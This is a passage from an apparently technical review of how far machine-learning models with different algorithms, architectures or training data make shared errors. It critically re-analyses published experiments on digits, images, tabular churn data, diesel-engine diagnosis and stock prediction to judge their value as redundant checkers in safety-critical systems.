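The road signs come close to such a test. The support vector machine made more errors than the fully connected network (294 against 247) but shared fewer with the original network (93 against 106). A model that makes more errors would be expected to share more of them, so the difference is some evidence that the change of family helped. However, the difference is only 13 photographs and comes from one trained model of each type, and the forest shared more errors with the original network than either did.

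The fully connected network, however, read all 45 stop signs correctly, including the three that the original network missed. The support vector machine got two of those three right and the forest none. Three photographs are too few to rank the algorithms, but they illustrate that a model sharing more of the original network's errors overall can still be the better check on the most important class of input.

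The last row of the table reports a check that uses no second model. Machida ran the original network again on the same digits, shifted two pixels to the left. The second run correctly classified 39 of the 109 digits the network had originally got wrong, more than the forest or the support vector machine did, but it also raised 323 false alarms. On stop signs, shifting the image exposed none of the three errors. Still, anyone who proposes a forest as a checker should first show that it works better than rerunning the original network on shifted images.

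Machida didn't train a second copy of the original network from a new random start in either experiment, so the results cannot show how much of the 58% exposure came from the deeper architecture and how much would have come from any retraining. They also cannot show how much of the overlap came from the shared training images, because that requires experiments that also vary the data.

### Do similar algorithms make similar errors?

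Insurers care about the same question because they would face many claims at once if many customers' models failed together. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, measured error correlations among a wider range of algorithms in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*.

The paper's first experiment used six models trained to predict median house values in Californian districts, with 16,512 districts for training and 4,128 for testing. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The errors of the random forest, boosted trees and generalized additive model were all strongly correlated with one another (above 0.7, by the paper's convention). A generalized additive model adds up one smooth curve per input variable. The errors of the two neural networks were strongly correlated with each other and with those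 of linear regression.

Li and colleagues conclude that similar algorithms produce similar errors, but these groups only loosely match algorithm families. An additive model is built more like a linear regression than a forest, yet its errors resembled the forest's. Differences in accuracy may explain the grouping better, if the networks and the linear model missed the same curved relationships that the other three models captured. The paper doesn't report the accuracies that would settle this.

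The house-price correlations also need a different reading from Machida's, because they compare the sizes and directions of numerical errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of an unpredictable part, such as a district's sea views that no input variable records, and a part due to the model. The unpredictable part is the same for every model. If its variance is σ² and each model adds an independent error with variance v, the correlation between the two models' total errors is:

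ρ = σ² / (σ² + v)

If 70% of each model's squared error cannot be predicted from the inputs, the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.7 even when the rest of their error is independent. A high correlation may therefore mean that the inputs lack information, which a different algorithm cannot supply.

For images, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Here the errors grouped more clearly by algorithm family. They were highly correlated between forests and boosted trees, between two ordinary neural networks, and between two convolutional networks. The convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of all the other models. This is the most favourable result for changing the algorithm family in any of these experiments, but it has a serious limitation because the researchers trained on only 2,000 photographs, tested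 on 500 and didn't try to make the models accurate. They did this to save computing time and get more varied errors. In van der Meulen and Revilla's data, pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently and pairs of reliable ones did not. If models behave in the same way, weak correlations between poorly trained models are little evidence of how well-trained ones would fail. Li and colleagues also measured the image correlations with a statistic called φK, whose values cannot be used in the formula for joint failure.

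Correlations were more widespread among eight language models fine-tuned on the same 900 or so sentences of financial news than among the image models. All eight are transformers, and each had already been trained on a large body of text, so their similarity has more than one possible cause.

### Trees and networks on tables

Neural networks are so much better than trees at classifying images that trees are poorly suited to checking them. The two perform more similarly on tables, in which each row lists facts such as a customer's age and account balance. The best tree methods for tables are usually gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

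In *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles*, Roy, Singh and Shaw (2026) counted the overlap directly. They trained two models to predict which of 10,000 bank customers would leave: XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, and a transformer adapted to tables. They tested each model on customers held out of its training data.

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
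|---|---|---|
| **Transformer right** | 7,892 | 534 |
| **Transformer wrong** | 489 | 1,085 |

XGBoost and the transformer have nearly equal error rates, 16.2% and 15.7%, so unequal error rates don't complicate this comparison as they do Machida's. If the errors were independent, both models would have been wrong about the same 255 or so customers. They were both wrong about more than four times as many, and ρ is 0.62. Each model was right on roughly a third of the other's errors, so about two errors in three went undetected, even though the models were well matched and came from different families.

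These counts may be unreliable, because the precision and recall in the same paper imply that the combined model made about 1,850 errors, while the overlap counts allow for only about 1,200. The correlation also comes from one dataset, and the paper doesn't compare it with the correlation between two transformers or between two boosted-tree models.

Roy and colleagues' explanation for the shared errors is still plausible. One customer was 35 and active, held one product and had a healthy balance, but left anyway. The transformer put the chance of leaving at 28% and XGBoost at 31%. Nothing in the table pointed to a departure, and perhaps a competitor had made a better offer. The models did disagree about another customer who left, who had the unusual combination of an active account and no balance. Only the transformer used that clue, and it put the chance of leaving at 62%, compared with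 XGBoost's 38%.

Much larger studies measure the benefit of combining models but don't count the errors the models share. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. An ensemble drawn from all the types beat each type on its own, even when that type already combined many settings of the same algorithm. Mixing algorithms therefore improved results more than varying the settings of one. Erickson and colleagues call the contest between boosted trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy", since both contribute to the best ensemble.

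Since then, the leading models for tables have changed. TabArena ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for each loss, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. Jia and Wang (2026) report in *Tabra Blends* that the top two entries in November 2026 were LimiX and Kumo, with about 2,018 and 1,996 points. Both are tabular foundation models, networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows. An ordinary forest is again much weaker than the best available model, as on the digits.

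Combining foundation models may also do little to correct their errors. Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 153 datasets in *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*. The best of six ways to combine them raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points over the best single model and took 253 times as much computing time. Tanna and colleagues attribute the small gain to the models being trained on similar artificial data and making errors on nearly the same inputs.

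Their main evidence for the overlap is the Q-statistic, which averaged 0.961. For two models, let a and d be the numbers of inputs on which both are right and both are wrong, and let b and c be the numbers on which only one is right. Then:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 for independent models and at most 1, but it easily gets close to 1 when both models are accurate, because a, the number of examples both get right, is then very large. A value of 0.961 is therefore weak evidence that two models are nearly identical. Machida's network and forest have a Q of about 0.99, and the bank models about 0.94. The tiny gain from combining the six models is better evidence of redundancy than Q is. The study that combined them did not test whether adding boosted trees would help more.

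### Why an average gain is not independence on hard inputs

Jia and Wang show where the benefit of averaging comes from. Let p and q be the predictions of two models, y the right answer, and S the average squared error. The improvement over the first model from averaging the two predictions is:

S(p) − S((p + q)/2) = E‖p − q‖²/4 − (S(q) − S(p))/2

The first term on the right is the reduction in error from disagreement, and the second is the increase from using a weaker partner. When a small version of Kumo was combined with part of LimiX, disagreement reduced the squared error by 1.24% and the weaker partner increased it by 0.16%, for a net reduction of 1.08%. Pairing the same version of Kumo with a larger version of itself reduced the error by only 0.24%.

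Such gains are also weak evidence of safety. If both models make the same wrong prediction on an input, p − q is zero and that input contributes nothing to the disagreement term in the formula, so all of the gain can come from other inputs. Suppose that two models estimate the distance to an obstacle 10,000 times. In 9,900 cases their errors are independent and typically about one metre. In the other 100, both overestimate the distance by ten metres. Averaging the two models' estimates cuts the mean squared error by about 25%, which would be a very large improvement on a leaderboard, but all 100 dangerous errors remain, and comparing the models would not reveal any of them.

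Rankings can exaggerate small gains further. The Kumo and LimiX combination finished 45 Elo points above the full version of LimiX. In a direct comparison, it had lower error on 27 datasets and higher error on 24, and its error was only 0.10% lower on average. Elo depends on how often a model beats the other models in the ranking, so slight improvements on many datasets can add up to a clear lead.

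*Instance hardness* is the machine-learning counterpart to Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function. *PyHard* (2021) estimates it by running a pool of different algorithms on the same dataset, so the hard examples are those that many of the algorithms get wrong. A second algorithm is least likely to help on these examples, and because there are few of them, they have little effect on an average over the whole test set.

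Counting shared errors directly avoids this problem, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few errors. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, a test set the size of MNIST's contains about ten of its failures. If a checker gets five of those ten right, the true share of the model's failures that it gets right could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

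## Experiments that separate the effect of data from the effect of method

An experiment that changes the training data as well as the algorithm, as Machida's did not, has four kinds of pair to compare. The formula for joint failure on a shared dataset gives the terms that move each pair's joint failure rate away from chance:

| | Same training data | Separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same algorithm** | Var(θA) + data term | Var(θA) |
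| **Different algorithms** | Cov(θA, θB) + data term | Cov(θA, θB) |

Comparing the columns isolates the effect of sharing data, and comparing the rows isolates the effect of the algorithm, as long as all the models are about equally accurate. If training on separate data also makes the models less accurate, the column comparison mixes the effect of sharing data with the effect of accuracy.

### Neural networks as program versions

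Partridge and Sharkey (1994), in *Neural computing for software reliability*, proposed using differently trained neural networks as the versions in an N-version system. Much of the attraction was that adding another network takes computer time but very little programmer time. Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, suggested exploiting this by training many more networks than the system needs and then choosing the best subset.

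Yates and Partridge also adapted Littlewood and Miller's model, treating each way of producing a network as a development method with its own difficulty function. They ranked four things an engineer could vary. Chandra and Yao (2005) restate the ranking in *Evolutionary Framework for the Construction of Diverse Hybrid Ensembles*, with method first, followed by the structure of the training set, the architecture and the initial conditions.

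"Method" here meant the type of network. In a multilayer perceptron, each hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of all the inputs. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit responds to inputs near a particular point. "Architecture" meant only the number of hidden units, and "initial conditions" meant the random starting weights.

This ranking favours changing the algorithm, but it came from artificial tasks with more than 150,000 examples. *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) mentions a task that Partridge and Yates used in the same period, which was to decide whether a line between given coordinates is longer than a reference length. Every example in such a task has a definite answer and a correct label, which rules out ambiguous cases and wrong labels, two common causes of shared error. With that much clean data, a second sample probably adds little.

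The evidence for ranking architecture low is also thin. In *Network Generalization Differences Quantified*, Partridge (1996) compared the effects of starting weights and the number of hidden units, but varied the number of hidden units only from 8 to 12, on a single dataset.

Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, used a less artificial task, letter recognition. They trained 68 perceptrons and 65 radial basis function networks to recognise distorted printed letters from 16 numerical features, then picked three sets of nine networks, each by a different measure of diversity. The set picked for having few shared errors contained eight perceptrons and only one radial basis function network, although the pool was almost evenly mixed, so a network of a different type was not necessarily a useful partner.

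The accuracy of these same sets depended heavily on whether the networks' wrong answers matched. When Partridge and Yates required a majority of the nine networks to be right, the sets succeeded on 82% to 86% of 4,000 test letters, less than the best single network's 89%. When the letter with the most votes won, even without a majority, the sets succeeded on 89% to 91%. Each network made the same errors under both rules, but the networks often misread a letter in different ways, which split the wrong votes.

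### A diesel engine and the case for data

Sharkey and Sharkey argued that the training data determine which function a network learns, so networks that have successfully learned the same examples will usually make the same guesses about new ones, whatever their starting weights, size or algorithm. This claim is too strong for algorithms, because training examples alone never determine the answers to new inputs. Their experiment also didn't test it, because they compared starting weights, training sets and sensors, but not algorithms.

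Networks monitoring a simulated ship's diesel engine had to recognise from cylinder pressure or temperature readings whether fuel injection was early, late or correct. When networks trained on pressure readings differed only in their starting weights, their error correlations were between 0.93 and 0.99. When each had its own 150 training examples, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, averaging 0.54 over the 36 pairs.

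Networks that used different readings overlapped least. Three quarters of their correlations were within 0.05 of zero, but a few were as high as 0.77. In those pairs, one network used temperature and the other used both temperature and pressure.

These correlations are imprecise because the networks made so few errors. The average network got about 98.3% of 314 test cases right, which leaves about five errors. If a second network is right on all five, the measured correlation is close to zero, but the second network's true accuracy on cases the first gets wrong could still be as low as 48%.

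*Diverse Neural-Net Solutions to a Fault-Diagnosis Problem* (1996) reports that a majority vote among three of these networks made no errors on the test set. Sharkey and Sharkey had chosen those three because they shared no errors on the same test set, which makes the result less impressive. The vote also made no errors on 100 further cases, but each network alone would be expected to make only one or two errors there.

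Another of Sharkey and Sharkey's experiments kept the training examples fixed and changed how they were presented. One network learned from the original pressure readings. Two others learned from the same readings after these had passed through another network, which in one case was untrained and had random weights. The three networks were 99.3%, 98.1% and 95.7% accurate and had no errors in common. Re-encoding the inputs is close to a change of algorithm, so this result suggests that shared examples need not lead to shared errors. However, Sharkey and Sharkey tried several encodings and kept two that produced no overlap, which was not difficult with so few errors.

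### Crossing data, architecture and starting weights

Gottschalk and colleagues filled all four cells of the table in one experiment. They trained pairs of convolutional networks in which the training data, the architecture and the initialiser (the probability distribution that supplies the random starting weights) were each either the same or different. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times. To create different training data, they split the training images into two non-overlapping halves.

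They used two collections of small images. From EMNIST they took handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR-10 has the ten kinds of object that Li and colleagues also used. The published correlations and accuracies are enough to calculate how often both networks were wrong:

| What differed | EMNIST ρ | EMNIST both wrong | CIFAR-10 ρ | CIFAR-10 both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw of weights | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22.3% |
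| Initialiser | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 22.6% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 22.7% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26.3% |
| All three | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 25.9% |

Separating the data was the only change that reduced the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the training data have the biggest impact. Their statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

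But separating the data did not make the two networks fail together less often. The joint failure rate stayed the same on the letters and rose by almost four percentage points on CIFAR-10, because the networks trained on separate data were less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 91.2% to about 89.7% on the letters and from 72.3% to about 66% on CIFAR-10, which cancelled or outweighed the effect of the lower correlation.

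This loss of accuracy is puzzling because, according to the paper, every network trained on half of the data to keep the combinations comparable, so accuracy should not have changed. If the pairs that shared data actually trained on all of it, the experiment compares two networks that both see everything with two that see half each. A team with a fixed number of labelled images faces the same choice, and splitting the data did not reduce joint failures. If every network did train on half, something else reduced the accuracy and may have affected the correlation too. At equal accuracy, a fall in ρ from 0.71 to 0.58 would have reduced joint failures on the letters from 6.5% to about 5.5%.

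When the networks had no training images in common, the correlation kept about 80% of its value on the letters and 90% on CIFAR-10. Using separate data removes the data term, so the remaining correlation comes from some images being harder than others for this kind of network. That difficulty can include faults in the collection, because both halves came from it. If the people who assembled it consistently mislabelled or left out some kind of letter, both halves have the same fault, and splitting the collection cannot reveal it.

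The architecture result needs even more care because the two networks were so similar. The first had two convolutional layers, and the second had the same two plus a third. The result shows that adding a similar layer to a small network does not change which images it gets wrong, but it is not evidence about replacing a convolutional network with a transformer or a forest.

### Errors that both networks were sure about

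If difficulty explains the overlap, errors should be much less correlated among images of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this using the networks' uncertainty as a stand-in for difficulty. They measured how widely each network spread its probability over the possible answers, added the two networks' figures for each image, and sorted the images into eight groups of equal size.

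In the group with the most uncertainty, the correlation on the letters fell to 0.45 for networks that shared data, architecture and initialiser, and to 0.27 for networks that differed in all three. Both values were still too high for independence. In the four groups with the least uncertainty, the correlation was at least 0.98 even when all three differed.

When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too, so neither disagreement nor low confidence would flag these errors. Wrong labels could produce this pattern, since two good networks would confidently give the same correct answer and both be counted as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many errors each group contained, and the most certain groups can't have had many.

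### Training networks to fail differently

Since changing the ingredients had not produced independence, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train for it directly. They trained two networks together and added a penalty to the usual objective. Whenever one network gives a wrong answer w, the other receives a penalty of

−log(1 − p(w))

where p(w) is the probability that this other network assigns to w. The penalty is near zero if it considers w unlikely and grows without limit as it becomes certain of w. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary accuracy.

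A moderate weight (λ = 7.5) lowered the correlation on the letters to about 0.5 and raised the share of letters that at least one network classified correctly by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. It also made each network slightly less accurate.

Heavier penalties made the networks' errors less correlated, but the networks were wrong together more often. At λ = 200, the correlation dropped below 0.3 and average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Even with zero correlation, two networks that are each wrong on 28% of letters would both be wrong on 7.8% of them, compared with 6.5% before any penalty.

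Another weakness is that the penalty only discourages the second network from repeating the first one's mistake, so the second network can avoid the penalty equally well by giving a different wrong answer. That would still help an alarm, but the error correlation would not reflect the improvement.

The results were similar with five networks. When trained separately, all five failed together on about 4% of letters. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so on roughly six letters in a million. A moderate penalty reduced the 4% to 3%, but a strong one raised it to 7%. Under the strong penalty, one network kept its accuracy of 91% while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%, so joint training had made the networks differ mostly by making four of them much less accurate. Another penalty, which directly targeted the correlation, made it negative but improved the combined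 results less than the original penalty had.

Giving the networks different views worked much better. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to show each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. Without any penalty, the average correlation was 0.24. These networks were only about 75% accurate, and weak models often have less correlated errors. But the CIFAR-10 networks were no more accurate and had a correlation of 0.73, so the different views probably account for most of the difference. In the diesel engine experiment, changing the sensor also had more effect than changing the training examples.

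### Data from another collection

Splitting one collection in half varies the data only mildly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image models, including some trained on entirely different collections. Their base model was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues found that highly accurate models rarely make mistakes on images that less accurate models get right. If that held generally, a weaker model would be almost useless for checking a stronger one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that the pattern arose because the leading models had been trained in similar ways, mostly on ImageNet with its labels.

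When two models had similar accuracy, exactly one of them was right on an average of 8.5% of images if the second model had a new random start, about 9.5% if it had new settings, 11.7% if it had a new architecture, 12.6% if it had a new objective and 18.4% if it had a new dataset. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 36%.

The order is clear, but the last two averages rest on only two and four models. The individual results, with exposure and correlation worked out from the published figures, are more informative:

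| Partner of the base model | What differs | Accuracy | Exactly one right | Share of base model's errors exposed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 76.2% | 8.5% | 17% | 0.76 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 27% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 25% | 0.65 |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, larger ImageNet collection | 77.9% | 12.5% | 29% | 0.65 |
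| CLIP-S | Collection and objective | 75.7% | 16.9% | 34% | 0.54 |
| ALIGN | Collection and objective, no ImageNet labels | 75.5% | 23.0% | 47% | 0.37 |

The first two rows give the comparison that Machida's experiments lacked. A second ResNet-50 trained from a new random start is right on 17% of the base model's errors, and a vision transformer trained on the same photographs is right on 27%. Across all 17 new architectures in the comparison, this share ranges from about 21% to 30%. Changing the architecture while keeping the data therefore adds about 4 to 13 percentage points to the share from retraining alone. That gain is real, but even 30% is far below the roughly 75% that independent errors would give.

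The base model and ALIGN, which was trained to match images with captions on a separate dataset, had the least overlap in their errors of any pair. The base model was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but averaging their outputs, after adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy, gave 83.4%. That is close to the limit for choosing between them, since at least one of the two was right on about 87.5% of images. Averaging two ResNet-50s gave only 77.3%.

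Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the errors of pairs like the base model and ALIGN as uncorrelated. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.37, these two models both fail on about 12.5% of images, more than twice the 5.8% expected if their errors were independent.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the data. The researchers acknowledge that when they changed the dataset, they also chose the objective, architecture and settings that suited it best. CLIP and ALIGN learn from captions, and the ALIGN model in this comparison was never trained on ImageNet's labels. ViT-S/16, the only model in the dataset group that kept the usual objective, was trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its errors were at least as correlated with the base model's as those of the transformer trained on the standard set.

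Two other models from the same paper allow a better comparison. EfficientNet-B3 was trained only on ImageNet and is 80.9% accurate. BiT-1k was trained mostly on JFT, a much larger collection of labelled images, before a final round of training on ImageNet, and is 82.9% accurate. The correlation with the base model's errors is about 0.66 for EfficientNet-B3 and about 0.52 for BiT-1k. A difference in training objective cannot explain this gap, because both models learned to predict labels. The additional data probably can, although both the amount and the source of the data changed.

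Training a final layer on ImageNet's labels, which the base model also learned from, raised ALIGN's accuracy from 75.5% to 84.7%. It also raised the correlation between ALIGN's errors and the base model's from 0.37 to about 0.48. ALIGN still became a better checker, because the share of the base model's errors it exposed rose from 47% to 53%.

Of the separately trained models, CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models with different architectures also had different strengths, but these didn't follow particular classes of image. An engineer could anticipate and plan around a weakness on one kind of object more easily than a weakness scattered over all kinds of image, even if the scattered weakness is just as useful for an alarm.

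Mania and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for models trained this differently. A small version of CLIP that had never been fitted to ImageNet's labels was only 63.3% accurate, yet it was right on about 29% of the images the base model got wrong, slightly more than the much more accurate vision transformer. However, the base model was right and CLIP was wrong on about 20% of all images, so flagging every disagreement between them would raise about three false alarms for each of the base model's errors that CLIP got right.

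### One large training set or two halves

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested what a team gains by splitting its only dataset. They trained two identical convolutional networks, each on half of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, and added the networks' outputs. They repeated the test with three versions of the network that store weights and activations in one or two bits.

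| Version | Two halves, each alone | Two halves combined | One network, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit activations | 99.42%, 99.56% | 99.57% | 99.58% |
| 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 99.41%, 99.44% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 2-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 99.45%, 99.30% | 99.57% | 99.61% |

Two networks trained on half of the MNIST digits each did no better together than one network trained on all of them. Doran and Reif consider splitting the data promising, but their other results favour sharing it. Combining two versions that had both learned from all 60,000 digits gave an accuracy between 99.63% and 99.66%. The margin over splitting is only about 6 to 16 digits in 10,000, and those pairs also differed in precision. Still, splitting showed no advantage on MNIST, which should suit it because training on 30,000 digits is nearly as good as training on 60,000.

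The paper does not report how often the two halves failed together, which is what matters for an alarm. It does report this for networks that shared all their data, and it separates identical wrong answers from different ones, which Machida's counts could not do. One convolutional network misread 42 of the 10,000 test digits. Its overlap with two possible partners follows from the published percentages:

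| Partner | Both wrong | Same wrong digit | Errors an alarm would catch | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 25 | 19 | 23 of 42 | 135 |
| Convolutional network with 2-bit activations | 24 | 21 | 21 of 42 | 25 |

When both networks were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong digit, so counting different wrong answers as alarms helps only slightly. Using a fully connected network as the partner instead of another convolutional one caught two more errors but raised 110 more false alarms. As in Machida's tests, the more different partner was also the weaker one, so the effect of its different design can't be separated from the effect of its weaker performance.

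### Why the rankings differ

Put on one scale, the experiments look less contradictory. The table gives the error correlation when only the random start differs, when the architecture differs and when the training data differ:

| Experiment | Random start | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine | 0.93 to 0.99 | Not tested | 0.54 on average |
| EMNIST letters | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
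| CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.60 (ViT-B/16) | 0.37 (ALIGN) |

In every row, different data leave the least overlap, and a new random start leaves the most or ties for the most within the precision of the figures. Yates and Partridge also ranked starting weights last, but they ranked network type above the training set, probably because they changed the network more. Their networks differed in how each unit responds to its inputs, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues only added a layer. Yates and Partridge's artificial data also had no labelling or collection faults for a second training set to correct.

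"Different data" covers an equally wide range. Two random halves of a collection differ only by chance, so training models on separate halves reduces the correlation between their errors modestly. A collection that other people assembled in a different way can have different gaps and labels. Models trained on such a collection had the least correlated errors on ImageNet, though an unknown part of that effect came from their training objectives.

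For a team with one dataset, the ImageNet results are the most relevant because they include large changes of architecture at nearly equal accuracy, with the same training images. They support using a different architecture instead of a second copy, but show that the two models would still share about 70% or more of the base model's errors. They don't show whether changing the algorithm family would do better. Testing that would require comparing a network and a forest of similar accuracy, trained both on one dataset and on two separately assembled ones, and none of these experiments did so.

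## Recurrent networks, other sequence models and trees on sequential data

Different algorithms trained on sequences, such as sentences, river levels or a patient's hourly readings, may fail differently because they retain information from different parts of the past.

### What each method keeps

A recurrent network's running state is all it retains of earlier steps. In the most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control how much of the state to keep and how much to overwrite. A transformer keeps every earlier position within a fixed window and works out afresh at each step which of them matter. A state-space model such as Mamba carries a compressed state of fixed size, like a recurrent network, but updates it more simply. For a single number h in that state:

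hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ·xₜ

Here xₜ is the new input, and in Mamba aₜ and bₜ depend on that input but not on the previous state. If aₜ stays at 0.9, an input keeps only about half a percent of its original weight after 50 steps. Values of aₜ closer to 1 preserve it longer, but the state can hold only a limited amount of information.

Random forests and boosted trees have no built-in way to represent order, so someone first has to turn the sequence into a row of features, such as the last five values and a 20-day average. A pattern that these features don't capture cannot affect the model's prediction.

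| Input | Recurrent network | Transformer | State-space model | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap between clue and answer | Clue may have faded | Clue still available within the window | Compression may have lost the clue | Clue survives only in a feature |
| Sudden change | Old state lingers | Can favour the newest steps | Old state lingers | Long averages react late |
| Longer sequence than in training | Same update still applies | May fail at unfamiliar lengths | Same update, but errors can build up | No effect if the features cover a fixed window |
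| Values beyond the training range | Can follow a trend, up to a ceiling | Can follow a trend | Can follow a trend | Prediction stays flat |

It is harder to tell whether different methods will fail on the same rare patterns. A tree can isolate a rare combination of features in one branch, and a transformer can copy from a similar case earlier in the same text, but no method can learn from examples that are missing from the training data.

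Experiments support some of these expectations. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) used artificial tasks such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. Recurrent networks whose update depends on their own state still worked on sequences of length 1,000 with every random seed. A transformer tested on three tasks learned two of them up to the training length but failed on longer sequences, and it never fully learned the third. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) found that a suitably regularised LSTM could predict unusually large values, in this case the flood from Hurricane Harvey, although its training data consisted mostly of low flows.

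Differences between the methods give no reason to expect different errors when the sequence does not contain the answer or when the training labels are consistently wrong. Preparing the data the same way for both methods can also cancel a difference between them. If a recurrent network and a set of trees both receive only the last five days of data, neither can use a clue from last month, so the network's memory is no advantage.

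### A stock-index study in which architecture mattered more than data

In the image experiments, changing the data usually reduced error correlation more than changing the architecture. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (Weinberg, 2025) reports the opposite for finance. Weinberg trained five types of model (an LSTM, a Decision Transformer, XGBoost, a random forest and logistic regression) on each of seven market series, which gave 35 models. The series included the S&P 500 index, the VIX index of expected volatility and IWM, a fund of small American companies. The stated task was to predict whether the S&P 500 would close higher the next day.

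According to Weinberg, the average correlation between predictions was 0.61 for models with the same architecture trained on different series, and 0.38 for models with different architectures, even when they were trained on the same series. In a yes-or-no task, the correlation between two models' predictions is closely related to the correlation between their errors, because the models agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. The two correlations are nearly equal when accuracy is close to 50%. The LSTM and the Decision Transformer trained on the VIX were each about 57% accurate, and given their published precision and recall, a prediction correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.38.

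On that basis, the Decision Transformer was right on about 35% of the LSTM's errors, and a second LSTM trained on the S&P 500 was right on about 17%. This would be a large benefit from changing the architecture. But the conversion assumes that all three models had the same prediction target, and the paper also states that the VIX models predicted the VIX. If so, the models had different targets, and their agreement is weak evidence about shared errors.

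The averages also come from a selected group. Weinberg kept only the nine models that were more than 52% accurate, none of which was an XGBoost model. Nine models form 36 pairs, of which eight share an architecture, seven share a series and 21 share neither. The paper lists six of the 36:

| Pair | Same architecture | Same series | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on VIX, LSTM on S&P 500 | Yes | No | 0.61 |
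| Decision Transformer on VIX, same on S&P 500 | Yes | No | 0.52 |
| Forest and logistic regression on IWM | No | Yes | 0.44 |
| LSTM and Decision Transformer on S&P 500 | No | Yes | 0.41 |
| LSTM and Decision Transformer on VIX | No | Yes | 0.38 |
| LSTM on VIX, forest on IWM | No | No | 0.35 |

The two same-architecture pairs average about 0.57, so the reported 0.61 must include unlisted pairs or be a mistake. With 286 test days, each correlation is uncertain by up to 0.1 either way, which is enough to explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.44. No pair shares both architecture and series, so there is no baseline for the correlation between models that differ only by retraining. All seven series also cover the same days and respond to the same economic news, so the "different data" were not very different.

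Weinberg's other evidence is that a vote among the best seven models was right on 60.1% of days, compared with 57.0% for the best single model and 52.8% for a vote among LSTMs trained on different series. The seven models were chosen for their accuracy and spanned three training series as well as four architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

The gain over the best model is also only about nine days. Weinberg calls it significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the days when exactly one of the two was right. A nine-day gain would be significant only if there were at most 21 such days. With correlations around 0.4, there should be about 50. The usual 95% interval for the vote's accuracy is about 54% to 66%, which includes the best model's 57%. Weinberg tried many combinations and reported the best, but does warn about data snooping.

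Even if this study had no flaws, its figure of 0.38 would be a poor guide to safety-critical systems with models that fail once in a thousand inputs. If the next day's direction is mostly noise, two models that had both found the best possible rule would give the same answer every day and share every error. A low correlation between models that are barely better than a coin toss may therefore mean that they have fitted different chance patterns. The Online Judge data are a poor guide to such systems too, because the programs were unreliable.

 

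### Accurate models agree because they are right

Like raw agreement, prediction correlation rises with accuracy. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, two models that are each right 95% of the time have a prediction correlation of 0.81 even when their errors are independent.

This affects a comparison by van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, who trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and logistic regression on the same Wikipedia comments. They conclude from correlations between predictions that the classifiers make different errors. The correlations cannot establish that, but they do allow a comparison of what changes the predictions most:

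| What differed | All classes | "Threat" class |
|---|---|---|
| Word representations given to one recurrent network | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent or convolutional network | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Recurrent network or logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Words or character strings given to logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Giving logistic regression character strings instead of words changed its predictions about as much as replacing it with a recurrent network did. A team that wants more varied predictions could therefore change the features as well as the algorithm, without collecting new data.

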